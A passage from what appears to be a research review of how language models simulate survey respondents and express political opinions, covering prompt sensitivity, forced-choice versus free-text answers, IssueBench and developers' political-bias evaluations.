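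Their October follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), adds to this case. A second sample of 100 real people scored lower than the best models, so the similarity score can't show that those models are worse than a new human sample of that size. The paper also reviews other work in which simulations predicted the results of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. In another project, researchers simulated 1,052 Americans, and the simulations based on interviews predicted people's answers almost as well as the people's own earlier answers did. Simulations based only on demographic details did worse. Simulations can also save money, since running the full questionnaire with 100 profiles on 11 new models cost about $15.

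Other tests in the August audit do separate the models from people. A classifier could tell simulated respondents from real ones almost perfectly for every model, but it did no better than chance when the simulated respondents came from a copula based on the full human sample. One reason is that the models avoided the ends of the answer scale, so the standard deviation of a respondent's answers was 0.79 points for models and 1.19 for people.

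The models' scores were reliable. The researchers gave the same 30 profiles to each of 31 models 20 times. On a measure where 1 means perfectly repeatable scores, the median was 0.87, compared with a published figure of 0.78 for people. However, a simulated employee can answer consistently and still answer differently from a real employee.

The audit also compared factor structure, meaning which items tend to receive similar answers. The work engagement questionnaire, for example, is supposed to measure vigor, dedication and absorption separately. The models' structure matched the human one with an average score of 0.859. However, the method looks for the best match between the two structures, and the average was still 0.764 after the researchers shuffled the item labels. For 10 of the 37 models, the real match was no better than chance. The evidence of a match was clearer for the work performance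 questionnaire, where the average was 0.828, compared with 0.365 after shuffling.

These differences affect the conclusions a researcher would draw. A regression trained on simulated employees and tested on real ones predicted performance less accurately, on average, than guessing the mean. The researchers also tested seven chains of effects that were not significant among the employees, and four of them were significant in the pooled simulated data. Pooling makes small effects easier to detect, but the median for single models was still two false positives out of seven.

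The prompt also affected these results. When the researchers wrote the profile as a paragraph instead of a list and left out two details, the models' ranking changed considerably (a rank correlation of 0.51). Asking the questions in English instead of Lithuanian moved the average answer to an item by 0.26 points, while repeating the same prompt moved it by 0.05.

These problems persist in newer models. The October follow-up tested 47 models with a corrected scoring method. In 5 of 10 product lines, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than sampling noise would explain, and it did not score higher by that much in any of the 10.

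### Asking for a whole distribution

A researcher can ask the model to estimate how a whole group would answer instead of simulating people one at a time. In March 2026, Gong, Sanders and Schneier compared the two methods in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, using 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. They divided people into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology, which gave 1,680 combinations of group and question.

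In the first method, GPT-4o-mini answered each question 20 times as a member of the group. In the second, it estimated once what percentage of the group would choose each option. Asking for percentages gave a more accurate average in 72.7% of combinations and a more accurate overall distribution in 77.3%. It also came much closer to the real spread of opinion, with a standard deviation that was too high by 0.042 on average, while the first method's was too low by 0.423.

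A likely reason is that a model asked to play one member of a group gives the group's typical answer. If 60% of moderates support a policy, "support" is the best guess for any one moderate, so twenty simulated moderates would show 100% support. Asking the model for percentages lets it express the disagreement within the group.

The study is limited by its use of GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model. The model's training data ended after the survey was published, so the data may include some of the results. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) cites earlier work that also found models better at describing a group's answers than at simulating them.

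Percentages for separate questions don't show whether people who support one policy also support another. The October follow-up by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found a similar trade-off in 14 "decision models", a new type of model that, instead of text, returns a probability for each point on a rating scale. On average, these probabilities matched the employees' answer frequencies much better than single rounded answers did. But 33 of the 47 ordinary models reproduced the correlations between items better than any decision model.

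### Giving simulated people stable differences

Demographic details may not be enough to simulate an individual. In the Lithuanian data, a regression on employees' profiles predicted their answers only 1.0% better than other employees' answer frequencies did. Real people with the same profile differ in ways the profile doesn't record, so realistic simulated respondents need some other source of individuality.

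In November, Bang and colleagues compared language models with the respondents to three American political surveys. To simulate each respondent, they told Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 26B and GPT-6.1 Sol the person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The simulated people followed their party too closely. Their opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in the human samples, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. GPT-6.1 Sol showed this pattern most strongly, perhaps partly because it answered all the questions in one reply while the other two answered them separately.

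Researchers usually try to fix this with a higher temperature, an instruction to be diverse or an invented life story. These methods can lower the correlations simply by making the answers more random. If the random parts of two answers are independent, then

observed correlation = correlation between stable opinions × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

Suppose simulated people's stable opinions on two issues have a correlation of 0.6, while answers in a human survey have a correlation of 0.3. Adding random noise to the simulated answers until those on each issue have a reliability of 0.5 lowers their correlation to 0.3. The simulation then matches the survey's correlation, but half of the variation in its answers is random.

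In one of the three surveys, most respondents answered again after ten days, and 8.1% of answers moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint. When Qwen simulated respondents using the usual methods, 14.9% to 18.1% of answers did, so a researcher using the simulated answers would have seen about twice as much change of opinion as there really was.

Bang and colleagues propose latent-predisposition personas, which add stable differences between people instead of noise. For each simulated person, they randomly draw a level of political engagement, the importance of six basic values, and a position on each issue relative to that person's party. Those with low engagement often depart from their party's line, unlike those with high engagement. The prompt describes these traits in ordinary sentences, such as "You rarely follow politics." The researchers then sharpen the answer probabilities,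 which works like lowering the temperature to 0.15, and adjust them to match real survey totals, usually within each party.

The researchers compared correlation errors at 90% of human reliability so that noise would not give any method an advantage. The new personas had the lowest error in all six combinations of the two open models and three surveys. For Qwen on the ten-day survey, their error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two samples of real people. The improvement held when the researchers reworded the questions for the second round, with the new personas keeping 90% of human reliability on Qwen, compared with at most 86% for the others. Results for GPT-6.1 Sol were mixed. The new personas had a lower error than the alternatives after adjustment to overall survey totals but a higher one after adjustment to party totals.

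Much of this realism comes from the researchers rather than the model. They adjust the answers to real survey results, so a match with those results is no evidence that the model knows public opinion. They also choose how much people deviate from their party. When they applied the same deviations directly to the answer probabilities, without describing them in the prompt, Qwen did almost as well (1.74 compared with 1.65). Gemma did much worse (2.46 compared with 1.70), so Gemma did contribute by turning the descriptions into coherent answers.

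Bang and colleagues also tested framing effects, changes in opinion caused by the way a message presents an issue. In a real experiment, people read news-style messages about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus and then gave their views on federal spending. The messages moved opinions on their own topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Simulated people with ordinary demographic personas moved by 0.64 on Qwen and 0.45 on Gemma. Those with the new personas moved by 0.39 to 0.48 on Qwen and 0.31 on Gemma. On Qwen, the pattern of effects across messages and topics closely matched the human one, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. A researcher could therefore use such a simulation to guess which message would have more effect, but would greatly overestimate the size of the effect.

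## Forced choices, free text and prompts from real use

Most of the experiments so far told a model to pick an answer from a list. Chatbot users rarely do that. They ask for an essay, an explanation or advice, and the reply can argue for one side, both or neither. Researchers who use forced choices to study how a model might influence its users assume that the same opinions appear in ordinary text. Researchers have tested this assumption by loosening the answer format, and later by replacing survey questions with requests typical of users.

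### Forcing an answer

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements, each with four response options and no neutral choice.

The researchers first reviewed earlier work and found 12 papers that used the test on language models. Ten of the 12 used prompts meant to make the model pick an option, and some didn't include the exact wording. One team described its forced choice as giving the model the freedom to show its biases. Only three of the 12 papers checked robustness beyond repeating the same prompts.

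Röttger and colleagues then gave the statements and options to ten instruction-tuned models without telling them that they had to choose. An answer was valid if it picked exactly one option. Four models, including both versions of GPT-4, gave no valid answers, and a version of GPT-3.5 gave one. The smallest Llama 2 chat model gave valid answers to 6.5% of the statements. Version 0.1 of Mistral 7B had the highest share, at 75.8%.

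The researchers read 100 of the invalid answers and found that only 6 were outright refusals. Although 95 contained a remark such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", 63 gave arguments for both sides of the statement and 22 gave arguments for one side. If a model would normally set out both sides, the option it picks when forced to choose may be a poor guide to what its users will read.

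The pressure needed to get an answer also varied between models. The researchers tried four instructions, ranging from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Under every instruction, neither version of GPT-4 gave more than a few valid answers, while both versions of GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. Mistral 7B v0.1 always chose an option. Getting a full set of answers from several models may therefore require a different prompt for each, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompt.

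Some developers have since allowed their models to disregard forced choices. *PoliticsBench* (2026) quotes an instruction from xAI, the developer of Grok, that lets the model ignore the restriction when a subjective political question forces "a certain format or partisan response". *PoliticsBench* itself uses open-ended role-play over several turns instead of direct survey questions.

### Ten ways to ask for an opinion

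Röttger and colleagues tested paraphrases on the two models that had given the most valid answers, Mistral 7B v0.1 and the newer of the two GPT-3.5 versions. They changed only the question that introduced the statements and options. All the prompts included the warning about losing a job, and the temperature was 0. For each model, the table shows the two wordings whose scores were furthest apart, on axes from −10 (left or libertarian) to 10 (right or authoritarian).

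| Model | Introductory question | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | "How do you perceive…" | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | "State your opinion on…" | −3.2 | −4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | "What is your perspective on…" | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | "How do you perceive…" | −6.0 | −3.5 |

Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings, but each moved by about 3 points on a chart 20 points wide. That is further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for the 2020 election, though the comparison depends on the test placing the two candidates so close together. A movement of 3 points matters most when researchers compare models with one another, because most models land in the same quadrant.

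The word "perceive" gave GPT-3.5 its more moderate economic score but Mistral its more left-wing one, so researchers can't correct for a wording by subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

On 23 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording of the prompt and disagreed under another. Mistral did so on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when it asked for its "view". Because the temperature was 0, these counts measure how often the wording changed the answer, but not how much it changed the probability of each answer.

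### From a list to free text

Röttger and colleagues next removed the answer options. They wrote ten prompts that asked for an opinion in a particular setting, such as a debate, a podcast, a newspaper commentary or a personal blog. The prompts still told the model to take a clear stance by agreeing or disagreeing, to keep the results comparable. This is less artificial than a list of options, but more forceful than most real requests. GPT-4 then labelled each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither.

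| Number of statements (out of 62) | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Both agreement and disagreement across the ten list prompts | 23 | 14 |
| Both agreement and disagreement across the ten free-text prompts | 13 | 10 |
| Mostly agreement with a list, mostly disagreement in free text | 19 | 23 |
| Mostly disagreement with a list, mostly agreement in free text | 0 | 0 |

On about a third of the statements, the usual answer reversed when the models wrote freely instead of choosing from a list. Every reversal was from agreement to disagreement, whereas some should have gone the other way if the format had only made the models less predictable. The models seem to have tended to agree when choosing from a list, to disagree when writing freely, or both. In a sample of 200 free-text answers that the researchers labelled by hand, 79% disagreed with the statement. As the paper acknowledges,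 this tendency to disagree probably also explains some of the greater stability of free text, because a model that disagrees with nearly everything rarely contradicts itself.

Both models also appeared more right-wing and more libertarian in free text. Among the changes that affected the economic score, 66.6% for GPT-3.5 and 70.0% for Mistral were from left to right. This may reflect a general shift towards disagreement more than ideology. When a model stops agreeing with a left-wing statement, its score moves to the right, and the reverse holds for right-wing statements. The direction of the overall change therefore depends on which statements the model had agreed with before. With a different set of statements, the same shift could have made free text look more left-wing.

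Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *LLM Tropes*. They gave the 62 statements to six open models with 420 prompt variations, which produced 156,240 responses. The variations combined 21 persona descriptions with 20 instructions, some of which asked for one of the four options and others for free text.

They measured the gap between the two formats with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Suppose a model agrees with the car ban in 80% of list answers and disagrees in 20%, but in free text agrees in 40%, disagrees in 40% and takes no side in 20%. The differences are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so the distance is half their sum, or 0.4. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap.

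Much like the models that Röttger and colleagues tested, Llama 3 tended to agree when given options and to disagree or stay neutral in free text. The gap between the two formats was much smaller for left-leaning personas in all six models, which Wright and colleagues take as further evidence that the models lean left by default. That seems plausible, but the classifier that labelled the free text was only 87% accurate, so labelling errors may account for part of every gap.

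In the more original part of the study, Wright and colleagues analyzed arguments instead of stances. They split about 70,000 free-text responses into sentences, grouped sentences with similar meanings, and used a language model to discard groups that contained no argument. This left 584 recurring arguments, which they call tropes. Most tropes appeared in the responses of at least two models. One trope is that marijuana is less harmful than other legal substances and has medical benefits.

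Political personas sharply changed which options models chose from a list, but the models' written arguments overlapped more. On social values, 32 tropes appeared under far-left, far-right and mainstream personas alike. The researchers separated supporting from opposing responses before looking for tropes, so a shared trope suggests that models with different personas sometimes argued for the same side. A persona may therefore change the chosen option more than it changes the text. However, the evidence covers only a small part of that text, because the method discarded 95% of the sentences as too unusual or too generic.

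How a model's answer is read can matter even when the prompt stays the same. Wang and colleagues found that a model's most probable first letter often differed from its written answer. They also shuffled the options ten times for each opinion question, and in five of the six models the written answers were more consistent than the letters. They measured consistency with entropy, which is 0 if the answer never changes. Under the mildest instruction, the smallest Llama 2 model had an entropy of 1.19 for letters and 0.41 for written answers. Part of that difference is misleading, because the model declined to answer about half the questions, and declining every time gives an entropy of 0.

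### Is the sensitivity in the model or in the scoring?

If a model's option letter and its written answer can disagree, some reported prompt sensitivity may come from how researchers read the output. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of it does. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with the instructions worded in 12 ways. They scored the answers first with conventional methods, such as comparing the probabilities of the option letters, and then with a language model that judged whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one.

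On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions under the conventional method, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, and the average rank correlation between versions rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a set of mathematics problems, though, a conventional method that recognized equivalent expressions was about as stable as the judge.

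This is a serious objection to studies that rely on first-token probabilities, including some of the best-known work on opinions. But all six benchmarks have right answers, and the results don't carry over directly to questions that have none. A benchmark score can also stay the same while individual answers change, as with the *AuAu* averages. Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of answers. For 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 versions changed whether the model was right, and the figure was 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. These figures exclude switches from one wrong answer to another, but in an opinion survey either kind of change could be a changed opinion.

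Röttger and colleagues' results directly test the objection on opinions. When the models had to choose from the list, their replies contained an option label, which leaves little room for misreading. The models still contradicted themselves on 23 and 14 statements.

GPT-4 may have misread some of the free-text answers, but this is unlikely to explain all the contradictions. In samples of 100 texts from each model, its labels matched the human ones for 99% of the Mistral texts and 100% of the GPT-3.5 texts. Each model wrote 620 texts, so a 1% error rate would mean about six wrong labels for Mistral. Even if each error created a contradiction on a different statement, they would account for only six of Mistral's ten contradictions. The GPT-3.5 sample contained no errors, but with only 100 texts checked, the true error rate could still be around 3%, or about 19 texts. To explain all 13 of GPT-3.5's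 contradictions, most of those errors would have to confuse agreement with disagreement, and on different statements.

Crude scoring thus explains much of the instability in accuracy scores and first-token answers, but not why these two models took opposite sides on the same statement.

### The same wordings on newer models

Those two models date from 2023. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models with the ten wordings from Röttger and colleagues. They used the Political Compass Test and two similar questionnaires, SapplyValues and 8Values, and separated the variation in scores due to the model from the variation due to the wording.

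| Scale | Share due to the model | Share due to the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 8Values, economic | 98.1% | 0.4% |
| Political Compass, economic | 96.9% | 0.5% |
| Political Compass, social | 94.8% | 0.6% |
| SapplyValues, economic | 94.5% | 0.9% |
| SapplyValues, progressive | 90.1% | 1.7% |

This is much more reassuring than the 2024 result, but the last column understates the effect of wording because it includes only shifts that the models share. If "perceive" moves one model to the left and another to the right, as it did in 2024, the effect goes into the remainder along with sampling noise. For the Political Compass Test, that remainder is about 3% of the variation on the economic axis and 5% on the social axis. Even if all of it came from wording, the typical movement would be about a fifth of the typical difference between models. That could swap two models with similar scores but would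 not reorder the whole ranking.

The percentages also depend on which models the researchers chose. Adding one with extreme views would raise the share attributed to differences between models without making any of the others more stable. Judging whether a particular model is stable requires knowing how many points its own score moved.

A model's questionnaire score may be stable and still be a poor predictor of its behavior on other tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues also had 26 models rate the political slant of 1,063 news articles, and the models' questionnaire scores did not significantly predict their errors. With only 26 models, the study could have missed a modest relationship, but Debevc and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They found that giving a model a political role affected its performance on other tasks, but the effect varied with the task and dataset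 and didn't simply follow from the model's quadrant.

### Free-text answers to survey statements

The Political Compass Test is a weak instrument. Its publishers have documented little of how they developed it, and it includes statements with no obvious political meaning, such as one about the accuracy of astrology. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared the test with politically relevant items from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades.

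The prompts came from the 89 statements in these two questionnaires, not from users. Agreeing with a statement usually means taking a left-wing or right-wing position, so the researchers used GPT-4 to write a paraphrase and a politically opposite version of each to balance this. They combined the three versions with ten introductions, such as "Please respond to the provided statement", and collected three answers to each prompt from each of 11 models, for a total of 88,110 responses. All but one of the introductions allowed free text.

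A classifier labelled the answers as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. For the left-wing statements, the bias score is

B_left = (agreements − disagreements) ÷ (agreements + disagreements + neutral answers)

and B_right is the same for right-wing statements. The overall score is

(B_right − B_left) ÷ 2

The score runs from −1 (fully left-wing) to 1 (fully right-wing). A model that agreed with everything would score 1 on both parts and 0 overall, so a tendency to agree can't be mistaken for a political opinion.

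No model scored as clearly right-wing. Base models were close to zero, most instruction-tuned models leaned left, and GPT-4 was near the center. The questionnaire affected the result, since GPT-3.5 looked more left-wing on the Political Compass Test than on the World Values Survey. Faulborn and colleagues illustrate this with two of GPT-3.5's answers. It agreed both that people who refuse to work shouldn't expect society's support and that the government should ensure everyone is provided for. A person could believe both, but the test would score the first answer as right-wing and the second as left-wing.

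The introduction mattered most for base models. The base version of the smallest Llama model looked moderately left-wing when the prompt asked it to give its opinion, and strongly right-wing when the prompt said "Please respond". Instruction-tuned models varied less, except for GPT-3.5. The introduction that asked for a rating from 1 to 5 changed scores much more than the free-text introductions did, and in no consistent direction.

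Faulborn and colleagues excluded unclear answers by keeping only those their classifier labeled with at least 90% confidence. This made the labels more accurate but removed about a third of the data. If the discarded answers were mostly hedged, the remaining ones would make the models look more opinionated than they were.

### Requests taken from real chats

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) took prompts from real use instead of improving the survey questions. They began with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of chatbot conversations. After filtering out irrelevant messages, they grouped the political ones by subject and identified 212 issues. They also found 8,700 political messages that asked for help with writing.

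Four annotators turned these into templates by replacing the subject with a blank and deleting slanted words. They left everything else unchanged, including spelling mistakes. A request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]". This produced 3,916 different templates. Combining them with three versions of each issue, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad", gave 2.49 million prompts.

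Scherrer and colleagues had no information about how users typically ask. IssueBench's templates help with this problem by replacing a researcher's list of wordings with wordings from users. But IssueBench gives every distinct template the same weight, however common it was. Removing the slant also makes the prompts more neutral than real ones, because the person who wanted the poem had asked for a positive one.

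The researchers tested eight models from late 2024 with 1,000 of the templates, sampling five responses to each prompt. Llama 3.1 70B labelled each response as only positive, mostly positive, neutral, mostly negative, only negative or a refusal. It sometimes confused "only" with "mostly", but almost never positive with negative.

Even when the prompt had no slant, every model took the same stance in at least half of its responses on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those its usual stance was positive or negative rather than neutral. Some of these stances are uncontroversial, such as opposition to racism, but others concern issues that divide the public. GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote in favor of gender-inclusive language but was usually neutral about the ethics of abortion.

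A consistent stance across hundreds of differently worded requests is good evidence that opinions in free text aren't just noise from the prompt. But the threshold for a clear stance is fairly loose, since a model could meet it on an issue while nearly half of its texts took a different stance. An issue's name can also make a particular answer more likely. "Helping the homeless" and "the reduction of carbon emissions" count as neutral prompts, but both describe something that sounds good.

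Slanted prompts changed the stance, as they should when a user asks for an argument. GPT-4o-mini usually wrote positively on 167 of the 212 issues when the prompt was positive and negatively on 197 when it was negative, though it often hedged by mentioning the other side. Its default stance still mattered. The more often it wrote entirely positive texts about an issue when the prompt didn't specify a stance, the less often it wrote entirely negative ones when asked to (a correlation of −0.65).

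The models took very similar stances. The clearest exceptions were on two issues in Chinese politics, where the largest Qwen model, from China, was less critical than the others. The researchers could also compare the models with American voters on 20 issues, using answers from the political quiz site iSideWith. On 17 of these issues, all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The site's users aren't a representative sample of voters, and the 20 issues may not be typical, so this is stronger evidence of a Democratic lean on those issues than of a general one.

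### The developers' own tests

AI companies have built their own tests, which measure how fairly a model treats political subjects more than which side it takes. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions that imitate what users might ask, on 100 topics drawn from US party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five versions of a question: emotionally charged liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and emotionally charged conservative. The neutral question about early motherhood is "Are young moms happy?" In the charged conservative version, the user asks why so many young women have been brainwashed against having children.

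A version of GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when the user hadn't asked for that, and refusing to answer without good reason. The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was slight on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate on charged ones. Charged liberal questions increased bias more than charged conservative ones did.

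This is a kind of prompt sensitivity test, since OpenAI expects a model to be equally objective whatever the slant of the question. But the five versions are different questions, so the answers should differ in content. The results therefore depend on whether the grader can tell a justified difference from a biased one. The grader comes from the same company as the models it grades, and from the same model family as those that did best.

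OpenAI also applied the scoring to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed any sign of political bias. The figure covers all responses, including those about recipes and computer code. If one response in a thousand were about politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 10% of the political ones were biased. OpenAI doesn't report the share of political conversations, so readers can't calculate the rate of bias among political responses.

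Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead uses pairs of requests, one from a left-leaning perspective and one from a right-leaning perspective, such as two requests about the parties' healthcare policies. The 1,350 pairs represent ways users might ask for help. They cover 150 topics, mostly in US politics, and nine types of task, including essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether both responses were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. It also recorded refusals and whether a response acknowledged the other side.

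| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic treats the first four as roughly equal. The Claude models ran with the system prompt from Anthropic's app, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably affect the results, so some of the difference between Claude and GPT-5 may come from the prompts.

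The choice of grader seems to matter less overall. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgments, compared with 85% between people in a similar exercise. The largest disagreement was about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses even-handed when one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

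A model could score high on Anthropic's test and still have a default opinion. It might write equally good essays for both parties on request but favor one side whenever the user doesn't specify. The neutral prompts in IssueBench would reveal this. Conversely, a model that gives balanced answers to neutral questions could refuse to argue for one of the parties.

Later versions of Claude scored about the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test can detect little further improvement at scores this high. Anthropic is also working with three outside organizations on a broader review of how its models handle freedom of expression, including political conversations.

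All these tests would be more convincing if they could detect a bias that researchers had created on purpose. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) come close to such a check in *From Constitutions to Control*. They generated 2,000 questions on 25 US political topics, with left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral wordings. They then trained three open models with rewards that favored liberal or conservative arguments to different degrees, and used a version of GPT-5.6 to judge whether liberal or conservative Americans would like each answer more.

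As the reward for conservative arguments rose, the judge rated all three models' answers as more conservative, including on topics left out of training. The measure therefore responds to a real change in a model's arguments. The study doesn't establish that the judge's neutral point is where Americans would put it.

Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors, in which people judged the slant of models' answers on contentious topics. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias. The perceived slant also depended on the prompt, since many of the models could be prompted to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted.

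## Why a changed prompt gives a changed opinion

The same change of wording can reverse a model's answer to one question and barely affect its answer to another, partly for arithmetic reasons.

### Near-ties

Suppose a model must answer "agree" or "disagree" on the car ban. Let d be the gap in log odds, meaning the logarithm of P(agree) ÷ P(disagree). Then

P(agree) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

When a model chooses between "agree" and "disagree", its probability P of agreeing depends on d, the logit for "agree" minus the logit for "disagree". If d is 0.2, P is 0.55. A new wording that lowers d by 0.5 reduces P to 0.43, so "disagree" becomes the top answer. If d is 4, the same shift only lowers P from 0.982 to 0.971. The slope of P with respect to d is P × (1 − P), so a small shift changes P about 14 times as much when d is 0 as when d is 4. If a new wording reverses the answer, the shift was larger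 than the original d, but that d may have been tiny.

Answers change most often when a model's top two options are nearly tied. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) tested 41 versions of open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They rotated each option through every position and counted a question as flipping if the model's choice ever changed. When a flipping question and a stable one were picked at random from the same benchmark, the top two options were closer together on the flipping question 85% of the time in the median case. The pattern held even among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so it doesn't just separate hard questions from easy ones. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) reports a similar result for small changes to French questions. In all six models, correct answers most often became wrong in the quarter of cases where the top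 two options had been closest.

Those questions have right answers, and the evidence on opinions is less direct. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* tested nine models on three paraphrases of each of 24 political questions. Eight of the nine took opposite stances on the Kashmir dispute depending on the paraphrase, five did so on whether religion should play a role in politics, and none did on whether Gulf states treat workers fairly. The researchers took one answer per paraphrase at a high temperature, so some of these reversals may be sampling noise. Sampling noise also reverses near-ties most often, so the pattern fits the explanation, but nobody measured how close the answers were.

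Some opinions are far from a tie. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that six models' average scores for the statement that climate change is an important problem ranged from 1.00 to 2.00. For the statement that climate change is not important, they ranged from −1.90 to −2.00. For a statement about modern art, most scores were close to zero with and without "not". A score near zero could come from a near-tie between agreement and disagreement or from a firm choice of a neutral answer.

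### Why equivalent prompts get different scores

Near-ties explain where answers flip, but not why rewording a question moves d at all. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, approach this by treating the model as a mathematical function. Each layer of the model turns the prompt into a vector of numbers called a hidden state. Let Δh be the difference between the hidden states of two equivalent prompts, and g the gradient, the rate at which an answer's log probability changes as the hidden state changes. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line, gives

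change in log probability ≈ g · Δh

The size of this change cannot exceed ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖, the product of the two vectors' lengths. If a model produced nearly identical hidden states for equivalent prompts, Δh would be close to zero, and so would the change in the answer's probability.

Liu and Chu found that language models move equivalent prompts further apart as they process them. They tested 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters, mostly on factual and common-sense multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not by enough to stop the upper limit from rising. An image classifier they trained for comparison brought pictures of the same category closer together through most of its layers.

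A high limit on how much the output can change doesn't mean that it will change much. The effect of Δh, the change in the hidden state, depends on its direction, since a change at right angles to the gradient has no first-order effect. This may explain why typing errors usually moved the hidden states further than layout changes or paraphrases did, yet Kamal and colleagues found that spelling mistakes changed fewer answers than layout did. The straight-line approximation is reliable only for small differences, and it's doubtful that the differences in the late layers are small enough.

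Liu and Chu also replaced one prompt's hidden state with the other's partway through the model. For Qwen1.5-4B on school science questions, the two prompts' log probabilities for the right answer normally differed by an average of 2.49, a factor of about 12. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way through reduced the difference to 1.66, and replacing it three-quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, a factor of about 2. This supports their claim that differences in hidden states cause prompt sensitivity. The test isn't very demanding, though, because almost any theory would predict that copying one prompt's hidden state into the other's run should make the outputs more similar.

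Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, break the score itself into parts. Their score v is the log odds of the correct answer. They hide words from the question and options in every possible combination, record v each time, and work out what each set of words contributes. For a pair of words, the joint contribution is

I = v(both words) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

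In "He is a green hand", this captures the meaning "beginner", which neither "green" nor "hand" has alone. The model's score equals the sum of the contributions of all the sets and the score with every word hidden.

One of their questions was which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt template switched the model's answer from dogs to chickens. The joint contribution of "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. In general, when a template change altered the answer, about half of the important contributions reversed sign. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same, which is possible because changes in different directions can cancel out in the total. A model may therefore pass a paraphrase test only because of which paraphrases happened to be used.

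Qin and colleagues calculated a sensitivity score for 50 open models. The score exaggerates some of the instability, since a contribution that falls from 0.11 to −0.01 counts as much as one that falls from 0.5 to −0.5. Larger models and instruction-tuned models had lower sensitivity, and adding one worked example to the prompt also lowered it a lot. These improvements were mostly in the contributions of small sets of words, while contributions that depend on many words at once remained unstable.

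The researchers found the same patterns on open-ended tasks, but neither they nor Liu and Chu tested political opinions. Their accounts explain how a trivial edit can move d, but not why the movement would favor one side of a political question, since an edit such as capitalization has no political content.

### Responding to surface cues

A model can also respond to features of a prompt other than its instructions. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested whether models of that period could judge if one sentence followed from another. Some prompts described this task correctly. Others described a different task, such as deciding whether the text was sports news, or included an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes.

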